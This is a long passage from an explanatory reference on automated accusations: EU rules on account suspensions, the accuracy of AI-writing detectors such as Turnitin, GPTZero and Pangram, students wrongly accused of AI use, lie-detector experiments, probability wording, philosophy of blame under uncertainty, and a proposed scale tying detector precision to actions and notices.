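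The designation did not settle the chatbot's status. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on search, although the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and did not separate its functions. They think the chat function may count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Designation adds duties to assess and reduce risks to society, including risks to fundamental rights, to undergo independent audits and to give researchers data. These duties do not entitle the teacher to a letter explaining her suspension, but a researcher might obtain figures on wrongful closures that no single user could demand, provided the regulator accepts the figures as evidence of a systemic risk.

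### Stronger rights for platform workers

EU law is more demanding when a person's job depends on their account. The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through an app, such as delivery riders and drivers, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The company must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and name a contact person who can discuss it. If the worker asks for a review, the company has two weeks to send a substantiated reply.

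The Digital Services Act (DSA) allows software to close an account and requires staff to get involved only if the user complains. The Platform Work Directive requires a person to make the decision before the account is closed, so a rider wrongly flagged for fraud on a Friday night shouldn't lose a weekend's pay waiting for a review. But the directive protects only people who work through the platform. A travel agent in Lyon who finds most of her clients on Instagram can lose as much income as the rider, but only the DSA covers her.

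### Individual notices or checks of the whole system

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that lawmakers rely too much on individual notices and appeals, as if a platform were a court ruling on one post at a time. Platforms make millions of decisions, whose quality depends mostly on earlier choices, such as which detector to use, where to set the threshold and how many reviewers to hire. Correcting one decision does not change those choices. A duty to explain every decision also encourages boilerplate, because no company can write millions of thoughtful explanations. Douek would put more effort into examining the system, through measures such as published plans, preserved records and bulk analysis of complaints.

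Several of the cases support her. Discord took two months of individual complaints to find a bug that its own records would have shown sooner. The outside bodies in Europe have issued thousands of default decisions about suspended accounts without anyone learning whether the accusations were true.

Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, defends the DSA's procedures as incentives. A platform that decides badly faces more complaints and has to pay for the disputes it loses, so it has a reason to improve the system that makes its decisions. The incentive is weak where platforms can ignore the outcome, as the figures for Meta suggest. Husovec also accepts, to a limited extent, Douek's suggestion that rights should depend on what is at stake, with a full procedure for closing an account and a much lighter one for labelling a sensitive post.

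A simpler reply is that checking a sample of a system's decisions doesn't identify most of the people it has wronged. The company that closed a million accounts found 60 mistakes in a random 1,000. It has probably wronged about 60,000 people, but it has identified only 60 of them. It could fix the detector and perhaps recheck cases like those 60. Anyone it still misses can get their account back only by appealing, and they can't argue their case unless the company has told them why it closed the account.

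Boilerplate is also less of a problem than it sounds. The notice to the teacher in Lyon is a template with slots for the dates, the opening words of the flagged text, the rule and the reason. Software could fill in most of these for 63,000 people a day, roughly the number Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026. The notice to Belo was useless because it contained no facts about Belo.

The two approaches work better together. A company that regularly reviews a sample of its closures learns each detector's precision, which Article 17 does not require it to report. It could then include that figure in the notice and have a person check every case from a low-precision detector before closure.

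## Labels and scores for suspected AI writing

The Digital Services Act doesn't help a student whose university suspects that ChatGPT wrote her essay. Like many account closures, the accusation often begins with a detector's score, but it is usually a teacher who reads the label or percentage and decides whether to accuse her.

### OpenAI's five labels

In January 2023, two months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI put a free detector of AI writing online. In a test on difficult English texts, it labelled 26% of the AI texts as "likely" AI-written and wrongly gave the same label to 9% of the human ones, according to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). The detector also had four weaker labels. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models* lists the scores behind all five and how often each one appeared in the test. The last column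 shows what each label would mean if AI had written one essay in five:

| AI-written? | Score | Human texts with this label | AI texts with this label | Chance that AI wrote the essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 0.1 | 5% | 2% | 9% |
| Unlikely | 0.1–0.45 | 15% | 10% | 14% |
| Unclear | 0.45–0.9 | 50% | 34% | 15% |
| Possibly | 0.9–0.98 | 21% | 28% | 25% |
| Likely | Above 0.98 | 9% | 26% | 42% |

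If AI wrote 200 of 1,000 essays and people wrote the other 800, the detector would give its worst label, "likely" AI-written, to 52 of the AI essays and 72 of the human ones. The label would be right for 52 of those 124 essays, or 42%, and most of the students who received it would have done nothing wrong. It would be right more than half the time only if AI had written more than about 26% of the essays.

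The weaker labels gave little information. "Possibly" raised the chance of AI writing only from 20% to 25%, and "unclear" meant almost the same as "unlikely". Human texts were also more likely to get one of the two suspicious labels (30%) than one of the two reassuring ones (20%).

OpenAI reserved the label "likely" for scores above 0.98 and told users not to base decisions mainly on the detector. But a high threshold gives little protection when the scores are badly calibrated. On OpenAI's ordinary validation texts, a random AI text would score higher than a random human text 97% of the time. On the difficult texts this fell to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI had not tested the detector on student essays, so schools couldn't know which figure to expect. By 20 July 2023 the company had withdrawn the detector because of its low accuracy.

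Other early detectors did poorly too. In *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023) tested 14 of them and judged them "neither accurate nor reliable", although the tools mostly erred by calling AI text human. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues found the opposite error with non-native English speakers. Detectors flagged more than 60% of their essays for TOEFL, an English test, but less than 10% of native speakers' essays, according to the summary in *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (Gaba and De Cristofaro, 2026). These results describe software from 2023, though people still cite them against detectors in general.

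### Turnitin's percentages

Many universities check essays for plagiarism with software from the company Turnitin, which added an AI detector in 2023. Turnitin says the detector scores each sentence between 0 and 1 and labels it as AI if the score is above a threshold. The lecturer sees the percentage of sentences labeled as AI, and could easily misread 84% as an 84% chance that the student cheated. In an essay of a few hundred words, the result tends to be all or nothing, so Turnitin may mark a partly AI-written essay as entirely AI-written.

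In May 2023, after checking 38.5 million submissions in six weeks, Turnitin began putting an asterisk beside scores under 20% because errors were more common in that range, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). Since 8 July 2024, Turnitin has shown only the asterisk for these scores, with no percentage or highlighted text, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide.

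Replacing a low score with an asterisk is a sensible way to treat weak evidence, because a lecturer can't confront a student with a score the detector doesn't show. But the asterisk still looks different from a result of 0%, so a suspicious lecturer can tell that the detector found something. Hiding low results may also make those just above the cut-off look more reliable than they are. According to *The Algorithm on Trial*, an article in the University of Melbourne's student magazine, Farrago, an essay marker at the university said that staff used to take a result of 20% or 30% to the course convenor.

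Turnitin aims to give scores of 20% or more to fewer than 1% of human-written documents, and accepts that it will miss some AI text as a result. Before each update, it tests the detector on 700,000 academic papers that predate ChatGPT. In those first six weeks, just under a tenth of submissions scored 20% or more. If the detector had wrongly flagged 1% of human-written essays at that level, up to 385,000 essays, or about one in ten of those flagged, could have been flagged by mistake. The true number may have been much lower, since 1% is meant as a maximum.

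Turnitin tells universities not to use its AI-writing percentage as the sole basis for action and leaves any finding of misconduct to them. Students can't see the report unless a lecturer downloads it and passes it on. Otherwise, a student has to respond to the percentage without knowing which sentences Turnitin flagged.

### How often newer detectors are wrong

The best recent evidence on false positives comes from Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. They ran two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Applicants in 2020 and 2021 could not have used ChatGPT, and hardly anyone could have in 2022, because it came out the day before the deadline. Almost any flag on those essays was therefore a mistake. These are the lowest and highest rates over the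 three years:

| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants wrongly flagged at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI written", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: also "mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
| GPTZero: also "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: AI only | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: also "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

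"Mixed" means that both a person and an AI seem to have contributed. If a university using Pangram had counted "mixed" results as flags, it would have wrongly flagged 11.9% of the 2022 applicants instead of 0.5%. The essays and the software are the same in both cases, so a company's advertised error rate means little unless the university acts on the label that the company tested.

The rates per applicant are higher because each person wrote five essays. If Pangram's errors in 2022 had been independent, a rate of 2.8% per essay would have given 13.2% of applicants at least one wrong flag. The actual figure was 11.9%, so most of these errors probably didn't share a cause.

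With error rates this low, a flag can be strong evidence of AI writing. In 2025 GPTZero flagged 29% of the essays as AI-written with high confidence, although the programme prohibited AI. If it still wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of human essays, about 99% of those flags were correct.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, are far more critical of the same two detectors. They tested 642 academic abstracts. Neither detector flagged any abstract from 2013–15, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023–25 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. The rates were 26.6% and 15.2% in theology, and 2.1% and 1.1% in chemistry. Abstracts with longer words and more academic vocabulary tended to score higher.

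Karr and colleagues contrast these rates with the companies' claims of fewer than 1% false positives, but acknowledge that some of the recent authors may have used AI. Most of the recent flags probably reflect AI use, because theologians used long words before ChatGPT too, and neither detector flagged any of the 74 older theology abstracts. With a sample that small, the false positive rate for theology could still be as high as 4%.

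In the study, researchers asked an AI model to improve the prose of each abstract without showing it the rest of the paper. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The researchers told the model to make at least some changes, so a simple grammar check might trigger fewer flags. But a student whose university allows AI polishing could still be falsely accused of cheating because a detector correctly flagged AI wording.

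The distinction between using AI and breaking a rule matters more as AI use spreads. The University of Technology Sydney article *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) warns that a high score could come from AI use that the student disclosed. Suppose that students used AI for 500 of 1,000 essays, and that 300 of those 500 stayed within the rules. A detector that flags 80% of the AI-assisted essays and 1% of the others would produce 405 flags. About 99% of the flagged essays would have involved AI, but only 160, or 40%, would be by students who broke a rule. A more accurate detector would hardly raise that 40%.

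Some groups may also face more errors than others. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested about 60,000 Reddit posts from autism communities and general ones with a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2. It flagged 1.9% of the posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of the others. With posts cut to equal length, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. That is four or five extra flags per 1,000 posts, and some of the flags may have been correct. Because the detector was built for an old model, the study can't establish whether current products have the same bias.

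Isley and colleagues found no higher error rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test, which seems to contradict Liang's result. But the detectors had changed since 2023, and the two studies looked at different writers and texts. Applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write more fluent English than most people who take TOEFL, and their essays were 250–500 words long. According to Chambers and Kelley, Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts of under 300 words. A university that runs a detector on first-year students' short answers therefore can't assume that Isley and colleagues' result applies.

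### What accused students go through

In 2024 Madeleine, a nursing student at Australian Catholic University, was on her final placement when she got an email headed "Academic Integrity Concern". Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, reports that the university accused her of using AI on an assignment and asked her to explain in writing why this might have happened. It took six months to clear her. Although the email called the matter only a "concern", the transcript employers saw during that time read "results withheld", which she believes is part of why she missed out on a graduate job.

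A paramedic student at the same university received a report with 84% of an essay highlighted. When the student asked for more evidence, the university sent a copy of the essay without the highlighting. Staff also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has stopped.

Internal documents showed nearly 6,000 misconduct cases at the university in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Tania Broadley, its deputy vice-chancellor, called those figures "substantially overstated" and said about a quarter of all referrals were dismissed. She said the university immediately dismissed any case that rested only on Turnitin's AI detector. But emails and documents obtained by Australia's ABC indicate the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

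At the University of Melbourne, a student learned of a similar accusation in March 2026, four months after handing in the essay. The evidence was inconsistent referencing and a Turnitin result of more than 50%. Farrago reports that the hearing lasted about five minutes and that the student faced only one question, whether there was any reason why the writing "might have come up as AI generated". The university dropped the case the following week. Under its stated policy, a Turnitin report alone can't support an allegation, but a marker told Farrago that staff are paid for 30 minutes per essay and would need about two hours to investigate one properly.

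Both universities asked the student to explain the detector's behaviour. An honest student can only guess at that, but can explain how they wrote the essay, so a lecturer could ask about that instead:

> Turnitin marked 54% of the sentences in your essay as likely AI-written, and I've attached its report. Turnitin is sometimes wrong, and some uses of AI are allowed on this course, so I haven't concluded that you broke a rule. Could you tell me how you wrote the essay and whether you used AI? Please bring any notes or drafts you have.

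Someone who cheated may have prepared an explanation, but the lecturer can ask about the essay's argument and sources. A student who kept no drafts can still discuss the essay.

There is little research on how much harm these accusations cause. *Students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (UTS, 2026), by Amanda White and Guy Curtis, describes a survey of 22 Australian students whose universities had investigated them for misconduct of any kind. More than half reported extremely severe anxiety during the investigation, and only three had normal levels of depression, anxiety and stress. Delays made the distress worse. One student, whose case took about six weeks, moved back to the family home because of the anxiety. The sample was very small, the students were recalling their feelings, and some had broken the rules.

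Gaba and De Cristofaro examined 3,789 Reddit posts about AI in high schools. Posts that mentioned detectors were 13 percentage points more likely to express negative emotion, and 19 points more likely in student communities. Students probably post about detectors mainly when they are already in trouble, so this doesn't show that detectors caused the distress. In a 2023 survey cited by Chambers and Kelley, 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI on an assignment. The share was twice as high among Black teenagers as among white and Latino ones. Some guilty teenagers will have called the accusation false, but classroom accusations are evidently common enough to need a fair procedure.

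### Courts and university policies

One such procedure failed at Adelphi University in New York. Orion Newby, a first-year student in its programme for autistic students, received a zero for a history essay after Turnitin reported a score of 100%. He denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors that classed the essay as human-written. According to the law firm LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026), the university's integrity officer both found him responsible and rejected his appeal. His only penalty was a plagiarism workshop, but Newsday reports that a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion.

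A court ruled for Newby on 28 January 2026 (the date given in Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*). It called the university's finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear his record. The professor and the integrity office could each assume that the other had checked the evidence. The professor had apparently believed that the office would examine the case independently, but the office told Newby that a group of faculty had already accepted the professor's evidence.

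The two favourable detector results were not strong evidence of innocence, because detectors miss a lot of AI text. GPTZero missed more than half of the polished abstracts in Karr and colleagues' test. But the university did not properly address the two results, although it had accepted the same kind of evidence against him.

Other evidence is easier to check. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) describes three AI cases decided in the summer of 2026 by the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for education disputes. A marketing student in Groningen had asked ChatGPT to reorganise his reference list, and ChatGPT introduced errors. He admitted this and produced an earlier list without the errors. The university still found fraud, partly because it believed that three sources cited in the text did not exist. The judge searched for them online, found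 all three and cleared him. The other two students lost their cases.

*AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* (Ali) reports that a Dubai court upheld a student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis with fabricated references. Anyone can check whether a reference exists, but neither a student nor a judge can check an AI detector's percentage score that way. If a university has both, it should base the accusation on the fabricated references and treat the score as the reason it checked the work.

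Even an innocent student may have to attach their name to a private accusation in public to challenge it in court. A student who sued the University of Michigan over discipline for AI use could not do so anonymously, according to the headline of Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026). An internal appeal avoids this. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, reports that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown got an F overturned this way.

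Several universities have decided to stop using AI detectors. The University of Waterloo in Canada dropped Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025, citing unreliability and bias against students whose first language isn't English (*Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin*, 2025). Curtin University in Australia chose to stop using Turnitin's detector from 1 January 2026 (*Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool*, 2025). The University of the Free State in South Africa announced that it would stop using all AI detection software from 1 July 2026 (du Toit, 2026).

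Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detection software in February 2026. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, told instructors that this brought the university into line with others such as Berkeley and Indiana. Some instructors were unhappy, and a post on the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) page complained that the change came without warning mid-semester and that lecturers needed more help with widespread unauthorised AI use, especially in online courses.

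Without a detector, lecturers will still suspect students, and their suspicions may be less accurate than a detector's results. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. Of the essays that officers thought were more likely to be by AI, GPTZero had classed only 68% as AI-written. If GPTZero was right, nearly a third of those suspicions were false.

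The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, and this difference remained after the researchers accounted for writing quality and GPTZero's classification. An applicant who loses marks this way receives no accusation, so has nothing to appeal. A university that drops its detector still needs a rule about how lecturers may act on a suspicion. Moving more assessment to supervised exams and presentations, as White and Curtis recommend, would leave fewer essays open to suspicion.

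### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Photographers have had a similar problem with labels. In May 2024 Meta began adding "Made with AI" to pictures on its platforms, often because the file's metadata showed that somebody had used an AI tool. Photographers objected that the label appeared on real photographs after minor retouching, such as removing a blemish in Photoshop. In July 2024 Meta changed the label to "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. That September it moved the label into a menu for pictures only edited with AI, and kept it in view on pictures that AI had generated.

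The metadata often showed correctly that someone had used an AI tool. Meta couldn't tell from it how much the tool had done, so it claimed more than the evidence supported when it labeled photographs "Made with AI". "AI info" is a much milder accusation against the photographer, but it is also vaguer, and viewers who don't click on it can't tell a retouched photograph from an invented scene. "Edited with an AI tool" would have been clearer whenever the metadata supported it.

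LeeYouk reports similar worries from creators consulted before the social feed that labels pictures "Possible AI Involvement" was built. One creator used AI to fit pictures to a magazine layout but didn't disclose it, fearing that people would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. Another described a backlash against an artist who had used AI only to adjust the colours of an animation. The feed lets creators state which technique they used and why, and mark the part of the picture it changed.

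More detail didn't always make the labels more accurate. In the November 2026 study, 15 creators each uploaded the same three pictures with notes on how they were made. They often chose different techniques for the same picture, and one chose "audio cleanup" for all three. A false statement about AI use can therefore come from a confused creator as well as a detector.

The 15 viewers knew that labels could be wrong, and one asked, "What if AI is wrong?" But 12 believed that the system could accurately identify AI content. In LeeYouk's own test, its detector missed 27% of fully generated pictures and 65% of partly edited ones. The feed labels a picture "No AI involvement detected" when the detector finds no AI and the creator declares none. One viewer took this to mean that the system was "pretty confident that it was not machine generated". Because the detector misses so much, "not checked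 by a person" would be a safer label.

Disclosure also didn't restore trust. One viewer said of AI-generated pictures, "I inherently trust it less," even when the publisher was open about them. That distrust is reasonable for a fake picture of a war, but a photographer whose genuine picture is mislabeled may also lose credibility, however politely the platform words the label. The study couldn't measure that loss because LeeYouk used only AI pictures that the detector had correctly flagged. A follow-up could put "Possible AI Involvement" on genuine photographs, with and without a reply from the photographer beside the label, and test whether viewers believe the reply.

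## How people read stated confidence, and a scale of wording

A company that isn't sure whether a user broke a rule could say how sure it is. This would be honest, but people may misread the statement, and the user may feel just as accused. In the closest experiments, people judged whether strangers were lying, with help from an AI lie detector.

### Lie detectors and the people who use them

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 participants ten short personal accounts of an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline at work. Half were deceptive. Each account appeared beside a verdict from a lie detector the researchers had invented. They told one group that the detector was 54% accurate and the other that it was 89% accurate, and its verdicts were right about that often.

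The AI gave each verdict as a point on a line from −50 (a lie) to +50 (the truth), and participants marked their own judgment on an identical line. A point near the middle meant little confidence, and a point near either end meant high confidence. The more confident the AI was, the further people's answers were from its verdict, especially when the verdict was that somebody had lied. The researchers had expected people to stay closer to the 89% detector when it was more confident.

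Loconte and colleagues conclude that people reject confident accusations. That overstates the result, because the measure partly guarantees it. Somebody who ignored the AI and left every marker in the middle would be about 5 points from an undecided verdict and 45 from a very confident one. Adding the published distances to the middle of each confidence range shows roughly where people ended up when the AI said "lie":

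| AI's confidence in a lie | AI's position | Distance from the 54% detector | Distance from the 89% detector | People's answer, 54% detector | People's answer, 89% detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive | −5 | 5.8 | 7.9 | +1 | +3 |
| Poorly confident | −14.5 | 15.9 | 11.6 | +1 | −3 |
| Moderately confident | −24.5 | 21.0 | 14.9 | −3 | −10 |
| Confident | −34.5 | 27.2 | 25.2 | −7 | −9 |
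| Very confident | −45 | 39.5 | 26.4 | −6 | −19 |

With the 89% detector, people generally became more suspicious as its confidence rating rose, though their judgments were never as extreme as its ratings. With the 54% detector, their judgments stayed near the middle regardless of its rating.

The researchers also assigned the AI's confidence at random, so a very confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one. As a probability, −45 means a 95% chance of a lie, but a verdict from the 54% detector justified only 54%. People's average answer of −6 corresponds to 56%, which is close to that. With the 89% detector, their average of −19 corresponds to 69%, which is much too low.

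People agreed more strongly with the AI when it cleared someone than when it accused them, and this difference is harder to explain away. When the 89% detector was very confident that an account was true, people's average answer was about +30, compared with −19 for an equally confident accusation. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and worry about the social cost of wrongly calling somebody a liar. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies also differed more from its verdicts.

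People become less cautious when they have asked for a verdict. von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, had 2,040 judges each read one statement about somebody's weekend plans. The judges knew that half of the statements were lies. They earned a bonus for a correct answer, and an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. The detector was real this time and gave only a verdict of "true" or "false", with no confidence. Some judges saw its verdict automatically, while others could buy it for five pence. These are the results for the 510 judges in each group, with the counts worked out from the published percentages:

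| Detector's verdict | Judges who accused the writer | Correct accusations | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not offered | 19% | 40 | 58 |
| Shown to everyone | 30% | 94 | 61 |
| For sale | 32% | 83 | 79 |
| For sale, but then unavailable | 23% | 55 | 63 |

Only about a third of judges tried to buy a verdict from the lie detector. Of those who got one, 58% accused the writer, compared with 28% of those who tried but didn't get one. When the verdict was "lie", 85% of the judges who had bought it followed it, compared with only 40% of those who had seen it without asking. Of the statements the detector labelled lies, 63% were lies, and it mislabelled 47% of the true statements. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a paper on disclosing the quality of lie detectors, points out that the judges never learned the detector's overall accuracy, which was 67%.

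A lecturer who runs an essay through a detector because it seems suspicious, or a moderator who looks up the score before reading the case, has asked for a verdict much as the judges in the study did. von Schenk and colleagues suggest that asking may let people shift responsibility to the software. But judges who rated the detector above human judgment were also more likely to ask, so some may simply have trusted it.

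The participants in both experiments judged strangers, and none were accused themselves. The results are useful for training reviewers and lecturers, but a company can't use them to predict how a user would react to "we are 90% confident that you broke a rule".

They also cast doubt on human review as a remedy. Given a random lie and a random true account, the 89% detector would have rated the lie as more suspicious 90% of the time. People who had seen its verdicts would have done so only 76% of the time. Loconte and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that combining people with AI tends to help where people are better than the AI and to hurt where they are worse. Participants in the experiment saw only a paragraph of text and the verdict. A company's reviewer can do better by reading the rest of the conversation, the sign-in records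 and the user's explanation, preferably before seeing the detector's score.

### What people take "likely" to mean

Loconte and colleagues showed confidence as a position on a line, but most notices express it in words. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

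Official definitions differ too. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66%, while American intelligence agencies use it for 55–80%. "Likely" on OpenAI's withdrawn essay detector could mean a chance of only 42%.

Putting a number beside a probability term helps people read it as intended. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and found that they read the probability terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Their readings were more accurate when the range was printed beside the term. A follow-up in 24 countries, published in 2014, had similar results. A wrong number can still do harm, because it makes the claim look more precise.

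Phrases that express similar probabilities can also lead people to different decisions. In experiments that Karl Teigen and Wibecke Brun published in 1999, people were far more willing to recommend a treatment with "some possibility" of helping than one whose benefit was "quite uncertain", although they gave both phrases similar probabilities. Similarly, "you may have broken a rule" directs attention to the user's possible guilt, while "we don't know whether you broke a rule" makes it clearer that the user may be innocent.

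Readers can also take a hedge as politeness. Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert found in 2006 that when a doctor tells a patient they will "possibly" become deaf, many people think the doctor is being tactful, and they estimate a higher risk as a result. Someone accused of child exploitation might likewise read "may have" as a polite form of "did".

People who judge a case can also err in the other direction, by treating weak evidence of guilt as evidence of innocence. In two experiments by Kristy Martire and colleagues (2013), mock jurors read a forensic expert's evidence in a theft trial. When the evidence only weakly supported guilt, jurors tended to become less convinced of guilt than before, especially if the expert described its strength in words instead of numbers. They may have assumed that a prosecutor with a good case would have brought stronger evidence. A lecturer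 who reads "weak signs of AI writing" might similarly take the result as evidence that the student wrote the essay. This mistake favours the accused, but it could also lead a reviewer to dismiss a real threat of violence.

### Whether "you probably cheated" is an accusation

Clearer wording doesn't solve the problem if people can't blame in proportion to their confidence. Lara Buchak, in *Belief, Credence, and Norms* (2014), distinguishes belief, which is all or nothing, from credence, which is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. She argues that blame requires belief. If you believe that somebody stole a chocolate bar, you blame them a little. If you think there is a 20% chance that they robbed a hungry orphan, you withhold blame rather than blame them at 20% strength. On her view, the evidence determines only whether to blame someone, and the seriousness of the act determines how much.

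High confidence isn't always enough to justify belief either. Suppose someone has stolen your phone, only Jake and Barbara were in the room, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The chance that Jake did it is then 10 in 11, or 91%. Buchak thinks you should bet on Jake if only money is at stake, but you shouldn't believe he is the thief or blame him. Now suppose instead that men and women steal equally often, and a witness who is right 90% of the time says Jake took the phone. Then you may believe Jake did it, although the chance is slightly lower, at 90%.

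On this view, a lecturer who believes a student cheated makes the same accusation by saying "you probably cheated" as by saying "you cheated". If the lecturer only thinks cheating is very likely, without believing it outright, they have no grounds for blame, however carefully they phrase it.

Quanbeck's *Belief, Blame, and Inquiry* discusses an example that seems to support this. Someone who has been sober for eight months comes home smelling of wine that another guest spilled on them. James Fritz and Elizabeth Jackson imagine the person's spouse saying, "I'm quite confident you've begun drinking again," while denying any outright belief. They find this almost as objectionable as the belief itself.

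Quanbeck replies that belief, unlike credence, closes an inquiry. In Quanbeck's view, the spouse's remark offends because it suggests more suspicion than the evidence supports, and a credence that fits the evidence wrongs nobody. By this reasoning, a company that writes "Our system flagged this and we haven't decided what it means" leaves the question open, as long as it really hasn't decided. A company that prints "90% confident" when the true chance is 1% is closer to the spouse, because it suggests far more suspicion than the evidence supports.

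Wolfgang Schwarz questions Buchak's starting point. The word "belief" doesn't mention degrees, but neither does "desire", and all desires have some strength. If belief is a matter of degree, there may be no sharp line between suspecting somebody and accusing them.

Others defend statistical evidence. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, argues that such evidence should be enough on its own for a verdict, even in a criminal trial. In *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence* (2021), Ross notes that many opponents rely on norms meant for individual inquirers, and a court or company that has to decide thousands of cases may need different ones. In *Justice in epistemic gaps* (2021), Ross argues that refusing to act can be a serious injustice to the person harmed, for example when several firms could have caused an injury and nobody can show which one did. People defrauded by a user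 of an AI service could make the same complaint.

The objection also doesn't apply to every use of statistics. Enoch and Spectre, in *Statistical resentment*, ask why it would be wrong to resent a colleague for badmouthing you just because 95% of your co-workers badmouth each other. But they accept that a doctor would be negligent not to use statistics to make a diagnosis. Buchak similarly thinks a doctor may choose a drug because a condition is common in the patient's group, but that a police officer shouldn't stop more drivers from a group because impaired driving is more common in it. She argues that stopping drivers, unlike prescribing a drug, implies a judgment of their character.

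A company can therefore act on suspicion without blaming anyone if the action doesn't imply guilt. Locking an account after a strange sign-in is more like the doctor's choice, since the lock protects the owner. But closing an account for fraud implies that the owner is guilty, even if the notice is worded tentatively.

Whether a flag counts as statistical evidence in this sense depends on the claim it is used to support. Buchak's likely explanation for the phone case is causal. If Jake is guilty, the theft is the reason a witness saw him take the phone, but it isn't the reason he is a man. When a detector flags the retired teacher's scam email, the email's wording caused the flag, so the flag is direct though fallible evidence about the text, but almost no evidence about her purpose. To infer her intentions from the text, the company has to rely on what people who paste in such emails usually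 want, which is the same kind of reasoning as judging Jake guilty because he is a man.

### When a company should act

The law requires more certainty when the consequences are worse. Ross writes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that police in the United Kingdom need only reasonable grounds for suspicion to search somebody, while civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Ross suggests justifying these standards by asking how bad each kind of mistake would be.

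A company can do the same calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the user is guilty, and write *C*(wrong action) for the harm of acting against an innocent person and *C*(missed violation) for the harm of leaving a real violator alone. If the company acts, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *C*(wrong action). If it does nothing, the expected harm is *p* × *C*(missed violation). Acting is better when the first quantity is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

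*p* > *C*(wrong action) / (*C*(wrong action) + *C*(missed violation)).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. The examples here are illustrations, and other people might set the ratios differently:

| Wrong action : missed violation | Threshold | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | 20/21, or 95% | Permanently closing an account over spam |
| 1 to 1 | 1/2, or 50% | Suspending an account for a week over suspected fraud |
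| 1 to 10 | 1/11, or 9% | Pausing one chat for a few hours over suspected fraud |

A milder action requires less confidence because a mistake does less damage. *What Unconditional Credence in Individual Desert Claims Does Retributivism Require?* (*Illinois Law Review*) similarly argues that the demand for extreme certainty about who deserves criminal punishment comes partly from how harsh actual punishments are.

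A third option is to review the case. Suppose that, compared with a missed violation, a wrongful closure is 20 times as bad and a review is a tenth as bad. If reviews are always correct, review is the best choice whenever the chance of guilt is between 10% and 99.5%. Real reviewers' mistakes narrow this range, but it would still cover most of the cases that detectors flag.

The cost rule shouldn't decide whom to blame. If it did, a large enough benefit could justify blaming someone for belonging to a particular group. Buchak rejects such blame even if 99.9% of the group are thieves. A company therefore needs separate limits for what it does and what it says.

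### A scale of notices

The scale below is this reference's own proposal. It uses the three thresholds as boundaries, and nobody has tested it on users.

| Measured precision | Strongest claim | Heaviest action | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | None | None | Staff read a sample to measure precision |
| 9–50% | "Our system flagged this" | Pausing one chat, post or feature for up to a day | A person reads the item before the pause ends |
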